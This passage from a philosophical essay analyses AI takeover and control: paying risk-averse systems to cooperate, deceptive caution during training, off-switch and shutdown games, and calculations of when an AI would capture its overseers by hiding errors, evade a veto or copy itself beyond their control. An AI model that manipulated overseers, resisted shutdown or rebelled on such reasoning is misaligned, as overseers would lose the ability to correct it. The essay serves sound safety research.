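| 50% | 90% | 56% of everything | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of everything | $393 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 99.8% of everything | $622 |
| 90% | 90% | Everything | No offer works |

Once p reaches q, no payment can persuade the curved agent to cooperate. No payment, not even the whole universe, is worth more than 1 to it, so cooperation can't be worth more than q. In the formula, the price becomes infinite as q − p falls to zero. The price stays low until p is very close to q, because it rises by only about $230 each time the gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size. Salamon also saw that a very powerful system would have no reason to trade. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope that people could pay earlier,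 weaker systems to help make the later ones safe.

A much less extreme curve is enough. With α at 0.000001, the system treats gambles of around $1,000 almost as the pi system would, yet its price in the same situation is only about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Too much caution causes a different problem. With α at 1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than earn $394 with a 51 per cent chance of payment.

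These calculations are relevant to the second half of the advantage premise, that the system expects to gain more by removing human decision-making than by any agreement. A system with a curve like this could have an open-ended goal and an even chance of overthrowing the assembly and still do better by taking a small wage.

### Whether the caution would last

Companies can safely train a system only on small gambles, but the gamble that matters most is an attempt to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to be cautious when the stakes were low, then tested it on imaginary, astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", about 2 per cent of the time. The best methods raised this to about 70 per cent, which the paper describes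 as not yet reliable enough for a failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models of between 9 and 31 billion parameters using a written description of a cautious character instead of worked answers to gambles. They then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". For two of the models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on gambles. For the other two, direct training did as well or better. All four models also came to prefer quicker rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. Thornley is a co-author of both studies, and neither gave a model the chance to gain anything real.

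Without such training, leading models are not nearly cautious enough. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value models would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent when the average value was $10 million. An agent with an α of 0.01 would trade a 50 per cent chance of $20 million for a guaranteed $70. If a model would give up 15 per cent of the average value of a 50 per cent chance of getting everything, people would still have to offer it more than 42 per cent of everything to forgo the gamble.

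A more capable system might also reason its way out of being cautious. Many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 but would accept a hundred of them, and an AI system that expected to face many gambles might decide to take them all. An agent with the curve that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would not do this. It refuses a gamble X if the average of e^(−αX) is more than 1. For independent gambles these averages multiply, and several numbers above 1 have a product above 1, so an agent that would refuse each gamble also refuses the whole series. It also doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. This removes one way in which reflection might change the system's mind, but a system might change its goals for reasons other than inconsistency.

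A system that already had a linear goal could also pretend to be cautious during training and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this would defeat the plan, but they think it is less likely than with other training targets. Developers can calculate the right answer to any gamble they set, so they need never reward a wrong one by mistake. Developers might also be able to teach caution before a system understands its situation well enough to pretend. In one experiment that Thornley and MacAskill cite, 32 examples were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously. This suggests that models can learn caution quickly, but it is little evidence of how a system would behave with a real chance of taking over.

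### Bribes, threats and unwelcome risks

If ten cents a day can buy a system's cooperation, an enemy might outbid its developers. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system cares much more about whether it gets paid than about how much. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it $394 and a 50 per cent chance that an enemy will hand over the universe, it stays with the developers. The developers also have a record of paying, whereas an enemy's message might be a test.

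Threats are harder to deal with, because a utility curve that is nearly flat for large gains falls steeply for losses. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an agent that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and measures its wealth as the number of blue minus the number of red. No quantity of blue paperclips is worth more than 1 to it, while 2,000 red ones are worth 1 − e^20, or about −485 million. It would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Anyone able to make red paperclips could therefore have great power over it, but only to the extent that giving in to their threats makes the bad outcome less likely. An enemy who can't see what the system does can't reliably hold back if it obeys, while its developers can watch it much more closely.

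The same fear of losses might lead the system to seize power for protection. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something will produce 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful takeover would prevent it. Rebellion, with its even chance of success, cuts the risk to 10 per cent. Cooperation leaves it at 20 per cent, but the system has a 51 per cent chance of being able to spend its $394 on blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe only 0.0194 times as bad. The two options compare as follows, with a full catastrophe counting as 1:

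- Rebel: 0.1
- Cooperate: 0.098 + 0.102 × 0.0194 = 0.09998

Cooperation is only slightly better for the AI than rebellion, and a larger payment would widen the margin. But this reply depends on the money being useful in the worst case. If the AI feared something that money couldn't soften, such as the destruction of everything it valued, it would rebel, because cooperation would carry twice the risk of that outcome.

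People's decisions are hard to predict, which gives a cautious system some reason to stop people from making them. Thornley and MacAskill find that this barely raises the payment needed for the system to cooperate. In an example where a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18 at most, however unpredictable people are. Their unpredictability also harms a system that rebels and fails, and the system is slightly more likely to fail at rebellion than to cooperate and go unpaid.

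Their larger concession is that a system with a curve like this one that cared only about human welfare might refuse to carry out a decision that would almost certainly help people greatly, because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even do something drastic to prevent that future. They therefore advise companies to combine caution with goals such as following instructions and keeping within rules. This advice is sensible because assemblies accept small risks of disaster whenever they approve a dam or a new vaccine, and a system that wanted nothing for itself could still overrule them for being less cautious than it was.

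### Goals with a small linear part

A system may value several things at once, and one of them may have a linear curve. Take the agent with α at 0.01 and add a billionth of a unit of value for every dollar it controls, without limit:

V(w) = (1 − e^(−0.01w)) + w/1,000,000,000

| Wealth | Value of the satiable part | Value of the linear part |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.98 | 0.0000004 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
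| $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 |

The linear part makes almost no difference at the scale of a wage, but it accounts for almost all the value at the scale of a large economy. Suppose a successful rebellion would bring in $1 trillion. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.51, the price of cooperation was $393 without the linear part. With it, rebellion has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,001, or 500.5, and people would have to offer about $980 billion. At the same p and q, a small wage is enough to secure cooperation only if the prize is below about $20 million. If the system were 90 per cent sure of being paid, a small wage would be enough for prizes up to about $800 million.

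Thornley and MacAskill discuss this danger for a cheaper plan, in which developers would train a system to be cautious about "points" and pay it in points. The system might come to care about points and still want paperclips without limit. They recommend paying with real money instead, because money can buy whatever the system wants. If a system values paperclips linearly, knows what money will buy and acts on what it knows, it will treat money linearly too. Training it to be cautious with money must therefore change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. They expect the values to change, because a system with false beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training.

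This argument is persuasive for a large linear part but much less so for a tiny one. They suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. Even at $100,000, the linear part in the example adds only 0.0001, so it could change the system's choice only when the system valued two options almost equally. Training would therefore do very little to remove it. Questions about imaginary fortunes, like those Zhang and colleagues asked, might reveal it, if the system's answers matched how it would act.

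Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects trained systems to have goals of this mixed kind. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he supposes that training produces a goal with "a hundred pieces". He argues that a little more energy could probably always serve at least one piece a little better, and that one such piece is enough to make the system seek all the Sun's output. He adds that companies will keep making their systems more driven because driven systems earn more. In his example, a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another.

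Thornley and MacAskill weaken the commercial argument by pointing out that hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, and that their employers design bonuses to make them bolder with the fund's. An AI system might work just as hard for its owners while wanting little for itself. Yudkowsky's argument about the parts of an AI's goal is harder to answer. He doesn't show that the value of any part would rise linearly with resources, and a curve that looks straight at first may flatten later. But anyone who relies on an AI being satiable needs every part of its goal to level off, and nobody knows how to check this.

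### What it would cost to spare Earth

Even a system with a linear goal might leave people a domain of their own if it cost almost nothing. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that daylight still reaches Earth. Earth is a disc of radius r as seen from the Sun, at a distance d, so its share of the Sun's output is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares sparing that light to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. A system that doesn't care about people would do very slightly worse at everything it does care about if it let the light reach Earth. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight, since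 the system could probably do more with it than they could.

Commenters in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum thread about the essay ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence), replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. One proposed a different comparison. Suppose Arnault took over your company, which made $77 a year, and built it into a business making $170 billion. If you asked him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve, you would be asking to keep something you already had, and he might well agree.

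Yudkowsky could accept all this, because he claims only that the size of the Sun gives an indifferent system no reason to be generous. Several commenters thought he should have answered the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that such systems might care about people a little. In Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us*, an objector points out that there are still plenty of horses. Soares replies that horses survived after they stopped being useful because some people like having them around. He says an AI system would have to like having people around more than it liked anything else it could make from the same materials, and that nobody knows how to build such a system. The objector then expects the system to care "at least a tiny bit", enough to leave people alone. Soares calls this a common intuition and doesn't argue against it in depth.

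If a system values resources linearly and using the whole Sun is worth 1 to it, it will leave a gap for Earth's sunlight as long as Earth's survival is worth more than 0.00000000045 to it, ignoring anything else it gives up by doing so. Unlike what it would take to prevent a rebellion, the concern needed doesn't grow as the system reaches further stars, so a fixed concern for Earth that is enough at the scale of the Sun is also enough at the scale of the galaxy.

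One commenter objected that people have no special claim, since every earlier AI model might ask for an Earth too. A million such claims would take only 0.045 per cent of the Sun's output, though billions would matter. A better objection in the thread is that an AI might care about people a little, but not enough to spend resources on them. It might value each additional happy person, but slightly prefer the digits of pi it could compute with the same energy. If the value it placed on each grew linearly with quantity, it would spend all its energy on digits.

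The AI's concern for humans would also have to be of the right kind. A commenter asked why a system with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of something worse, such as a taste for exercising arbitrary power over others. Even real kindness might not extend to self-government. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that cared only whether people survived could keep them in a sealed habitat, where they might have little to govern, and use most of the sunlight itself.

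The system would give up more than sunlight by leaving people free. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that they would build a rival that took half the Sun's output from the system. The expected loss is then 0.0000005 of that output, about a thousand times the sunlight given up by sparing Earth. The system could lower this risk by watching people closely or forbidding certain research, but each measure would leave people less to decide for themselves. Sparing Earth would also set the system back more at the beginning, when nearly all its mines and factories would be there and a delay might put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

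### How steep the curve must be

The three curves imply very different answers to two questions. If a system already had resources equal to Earth's share of the Sun's output, what risk of losing everything would it accept to gain all of that output? If it already had all but Earth's share, what risk would it accept to gain the rest? Suppose Earth's share gives the forecaster its first ten days. The same share would give the lighthouse system far more spare parts than it could use.

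| System | Risk accepted to go from Earth's share to the whole Sun | Risk accepted to add Earth's share to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pi (linear) | All but 1 chance in 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Forecaster (diminishing) | 48% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| Lighthouse (bounded) | Almost none | Almost none |

The second column of risks is the relevant one for local self-government. Even the pi system wouldn't take Earth for its sunlight if the attempt carried a one in a billion chance of ruin, and a system with a flatter curve would gain even less by taking it. Resources alone therefore threaten local self-government only early on, when Earth is most of what there is to take and the curve is still steep, or once taking Earth has become practically free of risk. In the second case, almost any gain from more resources is reason enough to take Earth, unless the system has some concern for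 people that weighs against doing so. Otherwise, the threat to local self-government has to come mainly from what people might do to the system.

Civilisation-wide self-government is much easier to lose. It is at risk if the curve still rises noticeably between a modest share of resources and most of them, as the forecaster's does. The forecaster would gain only about nine days from 2.2 billion times as much computing, but it would accept nearly even odds of ruin for those nine days. If nobody opposed its expansion and the expansion used up nothing it valued, it wouldn't have to gamble, and even a much flatter curve would put self-government at risk.

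## Whether human decision-making is an obstacle to the AI

People can be an obstacle to an AI system because they hold resources it could use, including their own labour, and because they hold a veto over it. Either is enough to support the premise that human decision-making is an obstacle. Even if a system has almost no use for anything people own, their decisions could still seriously threaten its goals.

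### An AI that needs very little

The lighthouse system, which has to keep one lamp lit forever, has little use for anything beyond spare parts and a little electricity, and the assembly has no reason to refuse it those. But suppose ships start to navigate by satellite, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the assembly votes to close the lighthouse. The chance that the lamp is still lit after a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and after five centuries it is less than 1 per cent. Spare parts don't reduce this risk, so the system would gain far more from making that vote impossible than from any amount of extra resources.

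In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems about agents that people can shut down by pressing a button. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. The lighthouse system is as patient as an agent can be, since it gives the lamp in five hundred years the same weight as the lamp tonight.

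People can often remove the first obstacle by giving a system the resources it needs. Removing the second is harder to reconcile with self-government. If the assembly gave the lighthouse system a guarantee that the assembly could never revoke, its later decisions could not threaten the system, but it would lose the power to decide about the lighthouse.

### Power-to and power-over

Bales points out that one short argument from power-seeking to the loss of self-government uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, and that whenever one party gains power another loses it, so people will lose power. The first premise is about power-to, the ability to bring things about, which helps with many different goals. The second is true only of power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who discovers a cure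 for cancer and grows rich from it can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover. Similarly, an AI system that invented a better method of mining might leave everyone with more metal.

The argument therefore needs a reason why people would lose out if this system gained power, and Bales offers two. The system might seek power over people as a means to its goal, either to direct their work or to stop them from interfering. Or it might gain power-to in a way that leaves less for others, by stealing resources or using up the most accessible stocks. The first reason applies to the lighthouse system, and both apply to the pi system. Neither makes force inevitable, since a system might get labour and safety more easily through trade.

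Tarsney gives an example in which nobody's power comes at anyone else's expense. Some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can therefore bring about any order, which makes each absolutely powerful in Tarsney's sense. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. In that case, I have the power to get my pizza only if you lack the power to prevent it. He leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

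The pi system and the assembly meet Tarsney's condition, since they need the same electricity for different purposes and neither will give way. A veto is rivalrous even when the two sides agree, because a system can't guarantee that it will carry on if people can stop it whatever it does.

The example of the meek friends also shows that power in Tarsney's sense can guarantee little, because each friend has absolute power only as long as the others stay meek. Voters under a benevolent AI system that obeys them are in a similar position.

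### What a veto costs the AI

*The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August 2026 with a single author, Aaron Kingsley Clark, contains an attempt to put a price on the veto. Let X be how much of its goal an agent expects to achieve if nobody uses the veto, v the chance that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The agent's expected achievement is then

X − v × L.

Suppose the pi system expects to calculate 100 units of digits if people leave it running, and 80 fewer if they shut it down. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, its expected output is 100 − 0.1 × 80, or 92 units. With a 5 per cent chance, it is 96. The calculation doesn't depend on pi, so a system that made paperclips or mapped the stars would have the same reason to prefer a lower chance of shutdown.

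Clark's claim applies only to an agent whose goal is "settled", meaning that the agent doesn't treat people's objections as evidence about what its goal should be or expect people to catch its mistakes. A system could be certain that it wanted digits of pi and still value an engineer who might halt it on finding a bug. If such halts saved more digits than they lost, L would be negative and the veto would help the system. The claim also assumes that people keep supplying the same power and repairs. Clark admits that under these conditions the claim is nearly true by definition.

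It also doesn't show how strong the agent's reason to weaken the veto is. If the agent behaves well and people have almost no cause to stop it, v is close to zero and weakening the veto would gain it almost nothing. Even a small drawback or risk would then outweigh the gain.

When an agent does stand to lose a lot from the veto, it can accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them. Removing them would also remove whatever they supply, and a failed attempt would very likely provoke a shutdown. Clark compares the agent to an employee or a government contractor, who rarely overthrows the people they answer to but often lobbies them, withholds information from them and becomes hard to replace. The comparison suggests that an AI system would turn to quiet influence long before it tried force, at least while it still depended on people.

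### Caring for people and managing them

A system whose goal is for people to live good lives would fail if it killed them. The goal has to require people who are flourishing, because a system whose only goal was to minimise suffering could succeed in an empty world. But overseers sometimes stop a useful system for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as fear of a lawsuit or pressure from a politician. A system whose only goal was welfare would still have reason to make such interventions less likely, and it might do so without hurting anybody.

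Clark distinguishes two ways the chance of an intervention can fall. Suppose the overseers of an AI system that runs a hospital stop talking about replacing it. If they have read accurate records and concluded that it works well, the system has earned their trust. If it has hidden its errors, or kept them from sharing what they knew, the system has captured them. The overseers may be unable to tell which has happened. A system that values only welfare has no reason to prefer trust to capture, unless manipulating people reduces their welfare.

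On many theories of welfare, manipulating people harms them, because part of a good life is making up one's own mind. Clark therefore asks when this harm would be large enough to deter the system. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 200 oversee the AI system. Each person's welfare counts as one unit, and manipulating an overseer destroys half a unit, so the system loses 100 units by manipulating all 200. If it would gain 300 units by avoiding shutdowns, after allowing for every other loss and risk, it still has reason to manipulate them. Even if manipulation destroyed all of the overseers' welfare, the loss would be only 200 units.

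In general, let ρ be the overseers' share of the population, μ the share of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, and N the net gain from capture as a share of everyone's welfare. The harm to the overseers deters the system only if

μ × ρ ≥ N.

Manipulation can't destroy more than all of someone's welfare, so μ is at most 1 and ρ must be at least N. Deterring a 3 per cent gain in the town would take at least 300 overseers. For a system that serves all of humanity, Clark guesses that the veto-holders are the 20,000 or so people at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, or about 2.5 in every million of the world's 8.1 billion people. Deterring a gain of even a thousandth would take at least 8.1 million veto-holders.

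The result depends on three main conditions:

- The goal adds up everyone's welfare and gives each person equal weight. If the goal gave extra weight to the worst off, harm to a single overseer could count for much more.
- Capture harms only the overseers. If the system had to mislead the public as well, or if unaccountable rule harms everyone who lives under it, the cost would grow with the population.
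- The system's goal is settled, so it expects no benefit from being corrected.

The scale of the system's work matters too. Suppose it adds only 100 units to the 10,000 that the townspeople would otherwise have. A shutdown would lose only those 100 units, so capturing the overseers couldn't gain the system more than that, and the harm to the overseers would be enough to deter it.

The second condition is the hardest to accept. As Clark concedes, it excludes every well-developed philosophical theory on which the autonomy of the governed matters. The defence is that companies train systems on whatever they can measure, and autonomy is easily left out. That is plausible, but if a goal left out autonomy altogether, manipulation would not count as a harm, so there would be no threshold to calculate. Nobody knows the size of N, and it may be negative if influencing the overseers is risky enough.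 The threshold also doesn't cover a system that escapes its overseers by copying itself to computers they don't control.

The distinction between caring for people and obeying them is more secure than the threshold because it doesn't depend on these numbers. It also makes it harder to reject the premise that human decisions are an obstacle to the AI, since a system could aim for what is best for everyone and still be hindered by their decisions.

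### Why an AI might keep its off switch

An AI system that expects to benefit from correction has a reason to protect humans' power to veto its actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what a particular human wants, though it isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

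Suppose a system has a plan to reroute a region's power lines. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the plan would benefit people by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it would harm them by 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 unit, and switching itself off is worth 0. If people always recognise a bad plan and stop it, waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 units. Waiting is worth 6 units more than acting at once because people would stop the plan only when stopping it better served the system's goal.

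Now suppose that people make the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20, or 5.7 units, and the system should still wait. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the system becomes more confident that the plan is good.

| System's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if people never err | Value of waiting if they err 10% of the time | Error rate above which it acts alone |
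|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. If the robot is certain of what the human wants, waiting is best only if the human never errs. Their model assumes people err mostly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about people than the fixed error rate in the table. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has.

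A robot is sometimes right to act without waiting for human approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. This is a problem for self-government because a very capable system might come to treat an elected assembly much like the toddler. Designers can't prevent this just by making the system extremely unsure of what people want, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful.

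Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the system could also disable the off switch and study people's preferences by some other means before deciding what to do. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an uncertain agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that people's choices would reveal what they really prefer.

### When the AI knows things that people don't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a user asks an AI system to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI system knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally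 likely, and both of them want the highest score:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks permission, a user with the old version should refuse, which scores 0, because running the code would score −1 on average. A user with the new version should agree, for an average of 2. The overall average is 1. If the system instead runs code for the old version without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average is 1 for old-version code and 2.5 for new-version code, or 1.75 overall. The best policy for both the user and the system is for the system to bypass the user half the time.

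The human and the AI system could solve this problem if either could tell the other everything it knew. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can lead the system to defer less. The system can always leave the decision to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows. A system with better sensors and faster thinking than its overseers would be closer to the second case, although it might still have to ask them what they want.

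### Uncertainty about whose goal

The off-switch argument assumes an AI system that meets three conditions, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The pi system doesn't meet the first. It may be unsure about many things, but a vote to shut it down gives it no information that would help it calculate more digits. The argument therefore doesn't refute the obstacle premise for a system with an open-ended goal of its own, though the premise might be false for a system that meets all three conditions.

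Even that sort of system might not respect a vote. Suppose 100 people vote on a new road, and 51 of them would each gain 1 unit while the other 49 would each lose 10. The road wins by two votes but leaves people 439 units worse off in total. A system whose goal was to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and which was confident of these figures, would treat the result as a mistake. It would value the vote only as evidence of what people want, and so would discount it once it had better evidence, whereas an assembly's decisions are supposed to stand even when somebody else knows better.

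### Putting self-government into the goal

A more direct approach is to give the system a goal that includes human self-government. Clark argues that only a system that values its overseers' informed decisions for their own sake would have reason to stick to earning trust. Human decision-making would then be part of the system's goal, and the premise that it is an obstacle would fail.

It is hard to specify what counts as human self-government. If designers tell the system to make sure that elections take place, it might hold them on time and ignore the results. If they tell it to carry out whatever people vote for, it might shape opinion until people vote for what it already planned to do. If they require an off switch that always works, it might maintain the switch but keep anyone who could press it from seeing a reason to.

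The case of the working switch is the hardest to rule out, because people would also leave a veto unused if the system deserved their trust. Clark answers that it matters whose reasons keep people from pressing the switch. The test is whether the system's best plan would serve its goal just as well if people could always see accurately what the system did. If it would, the system is relying on trust, but if the plan would do worse, the system is benefiting from people's false beliefs about what it does. The hospital system that hides its errors fails this test, because accurate records might lead the overseers to replace it.

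This is a good test of whether a system gains from deceiving people, but it is not enough to show that people govern themselves. They must also be able to judge what they see, and Rost doubts they could do that with a superintelligence. Clark accepts that if they can't, even an honest system could not earn their informed trust.

Researchers who work on shutdown have tried to define more exactly what a usable veto requires. Thorstad asks that an agent shut down on request in certain circumstances and not try to prevent such requests. The second requirement excludes an agent that would obey every request but stops people from making any. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had asked for more, including that the agent not deceive people and that it tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button. But shutdown is only a small part of what an assembly decides. A goal that protected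 self-government would also have to cover the electricity cap, the law on who owns the data centre, and a vote to replace the system with one with different goals.

A correct definition would not settle how the system should pursue the goal. A system that wants as many free elections as possible would have reason to cancel this year's election if it expected the party leading in the polls to abolish the next ten. A strict rule against overriding any election would prevent this, but it would also require the system to accept a vote to give up self-government, even to another AI system.

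## How large an advantage the AI would need

An AI system can have a strong reason to get rid of an elected assembly and still leave it alone, because an attempt might fail or because a deal would serve it better. The advantage premise rules out both possibilities, and whether it is true depends on how much stronger the system is than people. Long before computers existed, political philosophers asked why anyone strong enough to take what they want should accept rules made together with weaker people.

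### Hobbes and Hume on unequal parties

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else, and to accept a common authority that protects them all. But if there had been a man whose power nobody could resist, Hobbes wrote, there would have been no reason why that man should not rule the rest as he saw fit. He used this to explain God's right to rule.

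In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered the opposite case, in which rational creatures live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing except by permission. He saw this as humanity's position towards animals. Women, though also the weaker party, did better in his account. He wrote that men had often used their combined strength to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the alliance against them and win a share in the rights of society.

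On Hobbes's account, an AI system has reason to obey an assembly's laws for as long as people could do it serious harm. Hobbes thought human beings were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest by a secret plot, but such a plot might not work against an AI that doesn't sleep and may have copies in a hundred data centres. People might then live pleasantly but keep their parliaments only by the AI's permission, as the weaker creatures in Hume's example keep their belongings. Many philosophers reject Hume's claim that justice doesn't cover creatures who can't make their resentment felt, since a patient in a coma can't resent a theft and still owns her house. Even if Hume is wrong about what the strong owe to the weak, he may be right that shared institutions are fragile when only one side can enforce them.

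### What the AI would weigh

Between Hobbes's equals and Hume's creatures there are many cases in which an AI system might or might not win. In essays from 2024 and 2025, Carlsmith set out what such a system would have to consider. It compares its best plan for taking power with the best thing it could do instead. Apart from its chance of success, the choice depends on four things:

- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
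- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- Failure aversion: how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
- Satisfaction: how good its best alternative is.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run, and if she fails the police may catch her. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she values the money and the life it would buy at 100, dislikes the lying and stealing by 30, dreads failure by 60 and values her present job at 20. If her chance of success is p, she steals if

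p × (100 − 30) − (1 − p) × 60 > 20.

When p is 0.5, the left-hand side is 5, so she stays honest. She would steal if p were above about 0.62. Her employer can prevent this with tighter security or a higher salary, and her parents may have helped by teaching her that stealing is wrong. Carlsmith expects AI safety to need a similar combination of limits on what systems can do and influence over their goals, neither of which has to be perfect.

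The classic argument for AI takeover, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, needs little of this arithmetic because it assumes that a single superintelligence could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Failure is then so unlikely that the system's dread of it makes no difference. Inhibitions also matter less, since a system that won't lie can look for a route that doesn't require lying. In the employee's case, p would be nearly 1 and the 30 would shrink towards 0, so she would steal if she valued the money even slightly more than her job. Without that assumption, it is much harder to infer from power's usefulness to a system that the system will try to take it.

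An inhibition about the result of a takeover is harder to get round than one about the means. If a system objects to people losing control of their own affairs, choosing a different method doesn't avoid the objection, because every successful takeover has that result. The system would need a way to make the assembly powerless that didn't count, by its own standard, as taking away people's control. Such a way might exist, because it is hard to define self-government without leaving gaps.

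Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have this sort of advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast, but doesn't take it for granted. By the time that system arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved computer security and might be monitoring the new one, and rival companies might have systems nearly as good.

### Why a deal beats a fight

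In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys things both sides want. In his model, two parties dispute something worth 1. The stronger party wins a fight with probability *p*. Whatever the outcome, fighting means a loss of *a* for the stronger party and *b* for the weaker party.

Fighting is worth p − a to the stronger party, so it accepts any share of at least that size. Fighting is worth (1 − p) − b to the weaker party, which will therefore let the other side have any share up to p + b. Both prefer a deal to a fight if the stronger party's share, x, satisfies

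p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b.

The two limits are a + b apart. As long as fighting costs anything, there is a deal that both sides prefer to it.

| | Evenly matched | Very unequal |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Cost of fighting to each side (a and b) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Least the AI system would accept | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Most that people would let it have | 0.6 | 1 |
| Share left for people | 40 to 60% | 0 to 2% |

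This seems to refute the advantage premise, because the AI system can always do at least as well from some agreement as from a fight. Even if the premise is false, the conclusion could still be true in the civilisation-wide sense, because the agreement itself may end self-government. If the dispute is about who decides how civilisation develops, a treaty that gives the AI system 98 per cent of the say has much the same effect as a human defeat.

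Local self-government could do much better, since people need only a small share to keep one planet. Two per cent of the Sun's output is more than 40 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the model doesn't determine where in the range the two sides will settle, and an AI system able to make a final offer could leave people with nothing. The range also shrinks as the losses from fighting fall. If the system were certain to win and would lose less by fighting than Earth's sunlight is worth to it, it would do better to fight than to accept any deal that left people that sunlight.

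In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems, whose position he compares to that of people who step on ant-hills. He thinks war is a serious risk even with the systems he considers, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI system puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, people put it at 30 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting. The system would demand at least 60 per cent and people would offer at most 40 per cent, so they could not reach a deal.

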